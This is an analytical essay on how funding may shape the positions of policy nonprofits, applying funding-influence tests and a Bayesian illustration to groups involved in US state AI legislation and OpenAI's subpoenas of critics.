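Funders often choose groups that already agree with them, so a group's agreement with its funder doesn't show that the money influenced its position. Economists have looked for better evidence by following thousands of nonprofits and the companies that fund them.

### Research on corporate giving

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues asked whether companies give to charity for political reasons. They studied 324 foundations attached to large US companies between 1998 and 2014. They used lobbying reports to identify the issues each company cared about, and committee assignments to identify the House members who dealt with those issues. Assignments change, so a representative can become important to a company while the needs of local charities stay much the same.

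The foundations gave more to charities in a representative's district when the representative sat on committees that mattered to their companies, and the companies' campaign donations followed the same pattern. When a representative left Congress, foundation giving to the district fell and later recovered. Nonprofits with a member of Congress on the board were more than four times as likely to receive corporate foundation grants as comparable nonprofits without one.

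To estimate how much corporate charity is political, the researchers assumed that campaign donations are entirely political and compared how strongly the two kinds of giving responded to committee assignments. Charity responded 6.3% as strongly, so they treated 6.3% of it as political. US companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, which puts the political part at $1.13 billion, about 2.5 times what political action committees gave to candidates in a year. The estimate would double if, for a company, a committee seat raised the value of campaign donations twice as much as the value of charity.

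These results are about why companies give. A company could benefit from a gift to a food bank in an important district even if the food bank said nothing about policy, because the district's representative only had to notice the gift. The study makes it more plausible that an AI company would give for political reasons, but it can't show that R Street or FIRE changed a position in return.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) came closer by examining what nonprofits told the government. It matched public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from companies' foundations. The sample included 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received at least one such grant and commented at least once.

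A company and a nonprofit picked at random had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule in a given year. If the company's foundation had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before, the chance was 0.133 percentage points higher than usual for that pair, a rise of 76%. The rise was 46% in a stricter comparison that also allowed for how active each organisation was that year. In that comparison, gifts made just after the comments showed no such link. If shared interests alone explained the pattern, later gifts should have been linked to the comments about as strongly as earlier ones.

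The researchers also compared the wording of comments, using software that gave extra weight to rare words. When a company had recently given to a nonprofit, their comments were more alike by 4.7% of a standard deviation, or 6.1% when the researchers compared each pair only with itself at other times. Both effects are small and fairly imprecise. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the larger one moves a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In a separate check, the researchers found no sign that nonprofits were using similar words to argue against their donors.

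Two explanations fit this pattern. Some nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, which Bertrand and colleagues call "comments-for-sale". Or there may be selection, where a company sees a rule coming, finds a nonprofit that already shares its view, and pays for it to speak up. The researchers doubt that companies could aim their gifts so precisely, but they don't rule it out. They note that large companies employ specialists who follow agencies every day, which would make precise timing easier.

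Companies can still affect policy by funding groups that already agree with them. When a company and its recent grantee had both commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. In those cases, agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about a third more often.

These averages can't show whether gifts influenced a particular group. The 76% rise could come from a few nonprofits that changed a lot or from many that changed slightly. The sample contains only charities, so it excludes trade associations like Chamber of Progress, and it covers gifts from company foundations but not direct gifts from companies. Nonprofits that specialise in research or policy, such as R Street and TechFreedom, seemed less responsive to gifts than others, but the statistical evidence for this is marginal at best.

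In *Tech money in civil society* (2022), Goldenfein and Mann studied groups more like EFF. They conceded that nobody can directly demonstrate a link between technology companies' money and the political aims of digital-rights groups. They still thought the money had probably influenced some of the groups' common arguments, such as the idea that people should have more control over their data. Goldenfein and Mann believed this idea hides conflicts between platforms and their users. But in 1973, 25 years before Google existed, a US government advisory committee recommended giving people more control over their records. Showing that the money influenced these groups requires evidence beyond the payments.

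### Five tests

Leaks, lawsuits and reporters have exposed a few cases in which a company clearly did influence a nonprofit, or tried to. Bertrand and colleagues collected many of them. They suggest five questions to ask about any group:

- Did it hold the position before it got the money?
- Does the position follow from principles it already applied elsewhere?
- Has it opposed its funders on something they cared about?
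- Does its text copy the industry's?
- Do drafts, contracts or emails show a funder shaping the position?

Timing is most revealing when a group changes its position. The leader of a Cleveland church had expressed concerns about a plan by the utility FirstEnergy, and members of the congregation had marched against it. In 2016 the utility's foundation gave the church $100,000, and the leader's name appeared first on a letter supporting the plan. A position that predates the money suggests agreement rather than influence, but does not prove it, because a group may keep a position for a funder's sake when it would otherwise have dropped it.

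A group's older principles are the strongest evidence of independent agreement when the group has applied them where its funders had nothing to gain. Technology companies had nothing to gain from FIRE's campus cases, for example. A principle that has only helped the funder is weaker evidence, since the group may have adopted it because of the funder.

A group that opposes a funder can lose its funding. Peabody Coal, a frequent donor to the NAACP's St. Louis branch, stopped giving after the branch criticised fossil fuels in comments to the federal environmental agency. Opposing a funder is a fair test of a group's independence only if the funder was paying at the time and cared about the outcome. A group risks much less money by criticising a company that has never funded it.

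Verbatim copying is easy to recognise. In 2014 the NAACP's Florida conference sent regulators comments taken word for word from the lobbying materials of Florida Power and Light, which had given it $225,000. In Ohio, hidden data in several grantees' testimony files showed that a lobbyist for a FirstEnergy company had created the files. Shared arguments are much weaker evidence of influence, because people who dislike a bill tend to notice the same problems. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. Chamber of Progress misread SB 1047 as requiring developers to rule out hazards before training a model, so another group's letter with the same misreading would suggest a common source. EFF, writing fifteen days later, objected instead to the penalties for a wrong certification.

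Direct evidence of influence is the strongest kind and the hardest to get. Emails showed that a Coca-Cola executive had edited an anti-obesity group's mission statement and suggested content for its website around the time the company gave it $1.5 million. A leaked Mobil Foundation budget for 1994 listed "Benefits to Mobil" for most of its grants, but this shows only why the donor gave, and it may have chosen groups that already agreed with it.

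The lack of such documents for AI companies means little. Abdalla and Abdalla point out in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that the tobacco industry's intentions became known because of litigation. They compare technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, but say they can't prove that these companies intend to influence anyone.

### How much a position should raise suspicion

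We can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, to judge how much a group's opposition to a bill reveals about the effect of its funding. All the inputs in this example are assumptions chosen to illustrate the reasoning, not estimates from any real group.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a group is money-driven, meaning it usually takes the position its funders want. A money-driven group would have a 95% chance of opposing the bill. A similar group that ignored its funders, or had none, would have a 60% chance, since many people dislike the bill anyway. The group then opposes the bill.

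Suppose 100 of 400 such groups are money-driven. If 95 of those 100 oppose the bill, along with 180 of the other 300, then 95 of the 275 opponents, or about 35%, are money-driven. Learning that a group opposes the bill should therefore raise a reader's estimate that it is money-driven only a little, from 25% to 35%.

Now suppose the group does something out of character, such as a privacy group asking legislators to let companies keep customers' data for longer. In this example, 5% of groups that ignore their funders would do this, compared with 50% of money-driven groups. Among the 400 groups, 50 money-driven ones and 15 others would take the position, so the chance that the group is money-driven should rise to 50 out of 65, or about 77%.

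| | Predictable opposition | Out-of-character position |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion beforehand (assumed) | 25% | 25% |
| Probability if the group is money-driven (assumed) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Probability if it is not (assumed) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Suspicion afterwards | 35% | 77% |
| Chance that money changed this position | 13% | 69% |

The last row is lower because a money-driven group may have agreed with its funders anyway. If money only pushes groups towards their funders' position, 60 of the 95 money-driven opponents would have opposed the bill without the money. In that case, money changed 35 of 275 positions, or 13%. This figure corresponds to counterfactual independence, and it is low for predictable opposition.

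Declining to oppose the bill would be more informative than opposing it. Only 5 of the 100 money-driven groups would decline, compared with 120 of the others, so the chance that a group is money-driven would fall from 25% to 4% if it declined. EFF's "support if amended" position on SB 1047 is evidence of this kind, but it is weaker than a plain refusal to oppose because EFF's amendments would have removed most of the duties that companies disliked.

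Faced with five bills, a group that distrusts licensing will probably oppose them all for that one reason, so the fifth opposition adds almost no new evidence. Critics sometimes list every bill a group has opposed as if each one added to the case. Under the same assumptions, counting five predictable oppositions separately would raise suspicion to 77%, the same level as one out-of-character position.

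The result also depends on the reader's initial estimate of the chance that a group is money-driven. A reader who starts at 10% should end at 15% after predictable opposition and 53% after an out-of-character position, while one who starts at 50% should end at 61% and 91%. We can't get the right starting figure from the research on corporate giving, because nobody has measured what share of policy groups are money-driven.

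### Positions on barring state AI laws

A federal proposal in 2025 made it easier to see which groups would side with the largest technology companies. In May a House committee advanced a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the moratorium would have stopped states and localities from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have made laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act unenforceable.

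The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1, as Representative Doris Matsui (2025) reminded colleagues when supporters tried to revive it that November. An executive order against state AI laws followed. By June 2026 the Commerce Department still hadn't published the evaluation of "onerous" state laws that the order called for, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

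The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* for the moratorium has 41 entries, including Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice, TechNet, Americans for Prosperity and the Abundance Institute. But not all AI developers supported the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in an article quoted in the committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

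EFF strongly opposed the moratorium in May 2025, arguing that it would favour companies. It noted that AI companies were already lobbying to delay and weaken Colorado's AI law, which it considered flawed but worth having. In a later letter to Congress, EFF objected to blocking state laws through the defence bill, a separate bill or an executive order. These positions are good evidence that EFF doesn't speak for Google and Meta, but weaker evidence that it would defy a donor, because it already refused money from both companies and so had none to lose.

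Mozilla took a bigger risk by signing a letter against the moratorium, because Google, which provides about three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue, supported the moratorium. The letter, from more than 140 organisations, appears in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology also signed, a year after receiving a grant from Stand Together Trust, whose sister organisation Americans for Prosperity backed the moratorium. EFF, one of the moratorium's clearest opponents, did not sign, so the letter is not a complete list of opponents.

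R Street isn't on the Senate committee's list, but it later took a similar, though narrower, position. In January 2026 it published *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, which asked Congress to override some state AI laws temporarily rather than ban enforcement of nearly all of them for ten years.

R Street asked Congress to override state AI laws, although free-market groups often defend the states against Washington. Its analyst Adam Thierer addressed the issue in a June 2025 essay on the moratorium and "the Proper Understanding of American Federalism", which he later cited in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. In a 2014 book, years before joining R Street, he had also argued for letting people develop new technology without official permission. A preference for light regulation explains both positions, and for R Street it seems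 to outweigh any preference for leaving decisions to the states.

Chamber of Progress isn't on the list, although two of its partners, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, are. It may have disagreed with them, or it may not have wanted its name on a provision in a Republican budget bill because it lobbies Democrats. Its statements from mid-2025 would help settle this.

FIRE is on neither the list of the moratorium's supporters nor the opponents' letter, and its view of the moratorium is unknown. It had a reason to favor the moratorium, which would have blocked many bills like TRAIGA, a Texas proposal. FIRE has said such bills conflict with "the expressive rights of the people building and using AI models". But it has also welcomed signs that states are choosing to rely on existing laws, which they can do without Congress stopping them from legislating.

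Concern for free speech doesn't determine a group's position on state AI laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in *Knight Institute Opposes Government's Proposal to Preempt State AI Regulations* that sweeping limits on states' power to regulate AI raise constitutional concerns of their own. The Knight Foundation, which helped set up the institute, has also funded R Street, so its money has gone to groups on both sides of the argument over state AI laws.

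### EFF and the copyright bill AB 412

EFF sided with AI companies' interests in June 2026, when it opposed AB 412, a California bill that would require developers of generative AI to keep a list of the copyrighted works they used to train their models. Such a list could help copyright owners prove their cases, so the companies they are suing would benefit if the bill failed.

In a letter to the chair of the state Senate's privacy committee, EFF (2026) called the requirement impossible to meet. The Copyright Office has no reliable way to search its records automatically, and owners can register a work after a developer has searched for it. A single website may contain millions of posts and photographs with no copyright information. Lawmakers had exempted universities and governments, but EFF complained that the bill would still cover independent and open-source developers and help the large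 companies that could afford to comply.

EFF also argued that the bill treats AI training as infringement before courts have decided the question. It cited more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies and earlier rulings that let search engines and plagiarism detectors use copyrighted work without permission.

That argument fits EFF's history. EFF represented StreamCast, a maker of file-sharing software, against film studios and record companies in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2005. The earliest settlement on Goldenfein and Mann's list, Google's in the Buzz case, came five years later. The timing doesn't rule out influence, because Google could have made earlier gifts and has often benefited from EFF's view of copyright. But EFF had long argued for broad rights to reuse copyrighted material, so its opposition to AB 412 was predictable and, as in the Bayesian example,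 should raise suspicion only a little.

In the letter, EFF argued that federal copyright law may override AB 412, though a year earlier it had objected to Congress overriding state AI laws. The situations differ because Congress has already passed a detailed copyright law that reserves the subject for the federal government, while the moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. EFF had also opposed letting weaker federal privacy rules replace stronger state ones, so support for the moratorium would have been out of character and much more suspicious than the letter on AB 412.

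### Comparing four groups

The table applies the five tests to Chamber of Progress, R Street, FIRE and EFF. "None known" means only that no example has become public.

| Test | Chamber of Progress | R Street | FIRE | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position came before the money | No, companies funded it from the start | Unclear, because Google's gifts have no dates | Yes for campus speech, no for AI | Yes for software as speech; probably for copyright |
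| Fits older principles | Can't tell, since it has always had company money | Yes on light regulation | Yes on labels and chatbot limits; untested on safety reports | Yes on copyright, privacy and vague laws |
| Opposed its funders | Opposed Meta's age-check bills, most strongly after Meta left | None known | None known | Criticised the focus on future AI catastrophes, years after a grant to study AI risks |
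| Copied industry text | Doesn't apply, because it speaks for industry | Signed a joint letter with trade associations; drafter unknown | None known | None known |
| Direct evidence of influence | Emails show regular contact with Google, not control | None known | None known | None known |

These tests reveal little about Chamber of Progress, favorable or unfavorable, because they work best when a group has a record from before it received the funding. Its response to a dispute in which most of its current partners wanted something that conflicted with its stated principles would be more informative than anything on record.

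The missing evidence on R Street could support either influence or agreement. Dates for Google's gifts would show whether they began before the think tank started writing about AI. A paper criticising Google on antitrust or privacy while the money was arriving would count in R Street's favour. R Street openly shared the text of the August 2024 veto letter with Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, so the common wording was no secret, but the original file could show who drafted it.

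In a letter (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025), business associations supported the moratorium and warned of a "growing patchwork" of state laws. Seven months later, R Street's coalition asked for "a single, predictable standard". The two letters make the same familiar case in different words, as one would expect whether or not the groups coordinated.

FIRE's record is strong on timing and principle, but mostly on issues other than frontier AI. FIRE is also not known to have opposed the Koch network, its largest known source of money, on anything the network cared about. It has disagreed with OpenAI and YouTube, but neither is a known funder.

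EFF has the strongest evidence of independence from its funders, partly because its record goes back to 1990. But it disagreed with a funder over AI risks so long after the grant that it risked only possible future funding.

### Influence the tests would miss

A group could pass all five tests while money still influenced the debate as a whole. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in science through "industrial selection". A company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it. They then publish more and win promotions, and their views become more prominent. The researchers can be honest throughout, and the company never has to ask them for anything.

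The same thing could happen among policy groups. Suppose ten lawyers write about AI and the First Amendment, and five of them think that safety rules for developers are unconstitutional. If companies fund only those five, then ten years later most of the briefs, conferences and trained assistants will be on their side. All five would pass the tests, because they held that view before the money came and never copied any text. But a judge or legislator would still hear a lopsided debate.

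Money can also affect which topics a group works on. A charity with two technology lawyers can't follow every bill, and a grant for work on patents or deepfakes will take up part of their time. If nobody pays for work on frontier models, the charity may never write a letter that could be checked for a funder's influence. The funder doesn't have to intend this. OpenGlobalRights' *How do funders shape the digital rights agenda?* reports on a workshop for funders, nonprofits and academics. One participant's organisation relied mostly on a single foundation. When that foundation began changing its mission, many of its grantees wondered whether they had to change theirs. Funders at the workshop generally rated their own influence lower than the nonprofits rated it.

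Some critics of a funder may lose their funding or their jobs. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with Open Markets, its team studying monopoly power, after the team praised European antitrust action against Google. Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company and an important funder, had expressed displeasure. How much pressure Google applied is still unclear. Anyone who checked New America's later work for signs of influence would have been looking only at the work of people who stayed.

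Court settlements can also leave out critics. Fortune's *Google and Facebook's new tactic in the tech wars* (2012) reported that the parties to two privacy settlements proposed 22 recipients for the money but did not include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed complaints against both companies with federal regulators. The group survived, later received a share of the Beacon settlement, and signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium, but a smaller critic might not have lasted as long.

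Detecting this kind of influence requires studying the whole field instead of one group at a time. Researchers could count the lawyers and analysts working on each side of an issue before and after a large funder arrives, and find out what happened to groups that lost grants. Rejected applications would be especially useful because they show which groups funders passed over, but funders rarely publish them.

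## Asking the same questions of the bills' supporters

Some funders of the groups that sponsored the California bills have invested in an AI developer. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53.

### What the sponsors disclose

Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, worked on SB 53 and had three full-time employees when the bill became law (Goldman, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, 2025). Its *Donate* page names seven funders but gives no amounts. They include the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many AI safety groups. Encode says it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives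 at frontier AI companies.

That policy still allows donations from some people with a stake in the bills. Encode accepts gifts from rank-and-file employees and says it has received them from staff at every frontier AI company. Many of those employees own shares in their employer, so even a non-executive could give a large sum. The policy also doesn't mention investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If he paid for Encode's grant, an investor in a frontier developer funded Encode without breaking its rule.

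Encode's list may also be incomplete. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), Revanur told Politico in 2023 that most of Encode's money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The newspaper found that grantmakers linked to Omidyar were still giving to Encode. Omidyar isn't among the seven names on the list, though his money could reach Encode through a fund that is.

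Encode also makes political donations. In January 2026 it gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who introduced an AI safety bill days later. Encode may have picked a candidate who already agreed with it. The tax code bars 501(c)(3) charities from giving to candidates, so the payment must have come from another kind of entity, such as a 501(c)(4).

The Secure AI Project doesn't publicly disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner. Its application for tax exemption may list some early donors.

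A search for Economic Security California Action's funders would need to include its affiliates. The group backed SB 53 for different reasons than the safety groups did. In Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), the group praised CalCompute, the public computing cluster, as a way to reduce Amazon, Google and Microsoft's control over computing power. A donor worried about monopolies might fund that work without caring much about catastrophic risk.

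### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), according to Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc*, so its donors' names are private. Its income was $718,870 in 2023, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ, and $3,577,153 in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that summarises tax returns. Donors gave it about five times as much in the year it sponsored SB 1047. As with Chamber of Progress's jump in income in 2022, this doesn't show that the group changed its views.

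The Action Fund is easy to confuse with its sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, which has much more recorded funding. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants to the charity in 2023 and 2024. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to both organisations.

| Recipient | Source | Amount | Year |
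|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (charity) | Good Ventures | $9.2m in two grants | 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety (charity) | Open Philanthropy, exit grant | $1.9m | 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety (charity) | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $2.5m | 2023–2024 |
| Center for AI Safety (charity) | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.1m | Not stated |
| Action Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6m | Not stated |

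These rows shouldn't be added together. Good Ventures paid the $4,025,729 that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2023, but neither of its two payments matches the exit grant. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation may have paid that grant from a donor-advised fund, in which case it appears twice.

If the Action Fund received its $1.6 million grant in 2024, the grant was about 45% of that year's income, and the source of the other 55% is unknown. Without the grant, the group would have ended the year with about $160,000 in net assets, less than a month's spending, so losing this funder would have been hard on it. If the grant arrived in another year, the source of all the 2024 income is unknown.

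Open Philanthropy was already ending its support for the Center for AI Safety when Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) describes the last payment to the charity as roughly a year of operating support. The forum post says that neither the charity nor the Action Fund was receiving Open Philanthropy money when it was written. A critic who says that Moskovitz paid for SB 1047 through the Action Fund would need to show a payment to the Action Fund itself, and could check the charity's Form 990 to see whether it passed any money on.

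### The ties to Moskovitz and Anthropic

Critics of the safety groups argue that the bills served a donor's investments. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invested alongside Tallinn in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company.

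The Secure AI Project's known link to Moskovitz is through its staff. Nick Beckstead, who leads the project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and the project's policy director also worked there. People who leave a funder often keep its worldview, and they know whom to ask for money. But the Washington Examiner didn't report a grant from Moskovitz to the group. Coefficient Giving's published grants and Good Ventures' tax returns might show one, although a personal gift from him would appear in neither.

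Both groups replied to the newspaper without discussing their donors. Encode called itself nonpartisan, and the Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators of both parties and that the public wanted "responsible guardrails on AI". Those replies answered the article's main complaint, that the groups lean left.

Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic gave "technical assistance" on SB 53 and later supported the bill publicly. Anthropic also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm. Others had access too, since Wiener's staff held discussions with TechNet and the senator wrote to several AI companies asking for suggestions.

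Critics can cite the letter in which Encode (2025) and its co-sponsors told an Assembly committee that SB 53's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the state requires one, and it gains if less careful rivals have to spend money catching up. But the bill would be a poor way to keep newcomers out of the market, because its main duties fall only on large developers, including Anthropic.

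SB 1047 is better evidence of whether the sponsors follow Anthropic's lead. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Action Fund sponsored the bill while Anthropic was asking for substantial changes to it. The Action Fund's closest tie was to a different developer, xAI. Dan Hendrycks runs both the Action Fund and its sister charity, and according to the forum post, they advise xAI. Its owner, Elon Musk, said California should probably pass the bill. That tie deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's, though advising a company is different from taking its money.

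### Whether AI companies fund safety groups

The San Francisco Public Press wrote that some safety organisations are "directly funded by AI firms" but didn't name any. It then quoted Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, so a reader could easily conclude that Encode is one of them. Encode's stated policy rules out such funding, and the article doesn't report any payment to Encode from an AI firm.

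Gandhi did defend a change that companies wanted. In early September 2025, lawmakers narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections, which had covered contractors and board members, to employees responsible for critical safety risks. Gandhi said Encode took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, had supported earlier drafts and regretted the change. Encode was closer to the industry than they were on this point, but as a sponsor seeking the governor's signature, it had its own reason to compromise.

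AI companies pay some organisations that work on safety. FAR.AI, a research group, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it sells consulting to companies building frontier models, at market rates where practical. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither recipient sponsored the California bills or signed the sponsors' August 2025 letter, so these payments aren't evidence that AI companies fund the bills' sponsors.

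### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from nonprofit control. Encode filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. In 2025 OpenAI used the case to subpoena Encode and other nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprinted the nine requests to Encode. They included:

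- all documents about donations from Musk or his companies
- records showing every funder, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether its commercial rivals were behind the criticism. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that the group's support for Musk raised "legitimate questions". Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the groups of avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

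The public evidence for the suspicion was weak. Encode has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser, according to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. But advising the institute doesn't make its money his. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to the group.

Encode said it had no documents about Musk funding it, and it refused to hand over private communications. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the group's tax return showed income below $75,000. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Months before OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, the foundation had told the company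 that it had no relationship with Musk.

Answering was a burden for the groups even when they handed over little. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said every insurer he approached for legal coverage turned him down, at least one because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

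The court was also uneasy about how much OpenAI was asking for. In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further demands for documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI and any role Meta played in it (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, 2025). In October, Kwon said the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

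Musk lost the lawsuit on 18 May 2026. An advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she also dismissed his claim against Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. The verdict was about when he sued, so it did not settle who funds the nonprofits.

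### When a funding question becomes pressure

Asking Encode about Musk was fair. If one party to a lawsuit has paid for an outside group's brief, the other party and the judge have good reason to ask, and a short answer would have been enough.

The requests for every funder and every document about SB 53 are much harder to justify. Encode's conversations with legislators had no obvious bearing on Musk's complaint, but they would have been useful to a company lobbying on the bill. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another recipient, reportedly received a request for its documents on SB 1047. Kwon defended the wording as standard, because lawyers on each side negotiate what a recipient will produce. That works reasonably well between two large companies, but a charity with one employee may have to pay a lawyer just to begin negotiating.

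Calvin received his subpoena in August, while the Legislature was still considering SB 53, which made the pressure worse. Kwon said OpenAI didn't oppose the bill, and the Assembly committee's September list doesn't include OpenAI among the registered opponents. But OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important parts of the law.

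Outsiders can't easily prove intent, and OpenAI may have sincerely believed that Musk was coordinating its critics. The breadth of the requests is a better test because anyone can read them. The same objection would apply if a safety group sued a technology company and demanded NetChoice's full list of payers and all its messages about SB 1047, though asking whether that company had paid for a particular brief would be reasonable.

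### Company dues and a donor's philanthropy

Chamber of Progress's partners include companies that would have had to comply with the bills. A foundation that funds Encode usually has no compliance costs to avoid. It is funding advocacy for a view about what the law should be, which is closer to what the Koch network does when it funds R Street.

Moskovitz and Tallinn complicate that comparison because they invested in Anthropic, which the bills regulate. Their interest is more direct than the Koch network's. But investors normally want fewer duties for their companies, so the charge of self-interest depends on the bills hurting Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. To judge that charge, it would help to know how much of Anthropic each man still owns and whether he or a charity would keep the profit.

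Donors with no profit motive can still skew a field by choosing whom to fund. Good Ventures provided about 71% of the grants that Grantable records for the Center for AI Safety, and researchers who share Good Ventures' concern about catastrophe may find work more easily than those who don't.

Shared donors also make some coalitions look broader than they are. The sponsors' letter for SB 53 had 34 signatories, including the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode, and the AI Futures Project, which later received $1,305,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A legislator who gives less weight to the Koch network's grantees on the SB 1047 letter should do the same for these groups. That reasoning wouldn't apply to signatories such as the California Federation of Labor Unions without evidence that they shared those donors.

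Disclosure is incomplete on both sides. Neither Encode nor Chamber of Progress publishes the amounts it receives from each funder, so outsiders can't calculate the Future of Life Institute's share of Encode's income or Google's share of Chamber of Progress's. Naming a fund doesn't always identify the donor either, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists both Tallinn and Moskovitz as sources for some of its 2026 grants. The Secure AI Project is less open than Chamber of Progress, which at least names its partners.
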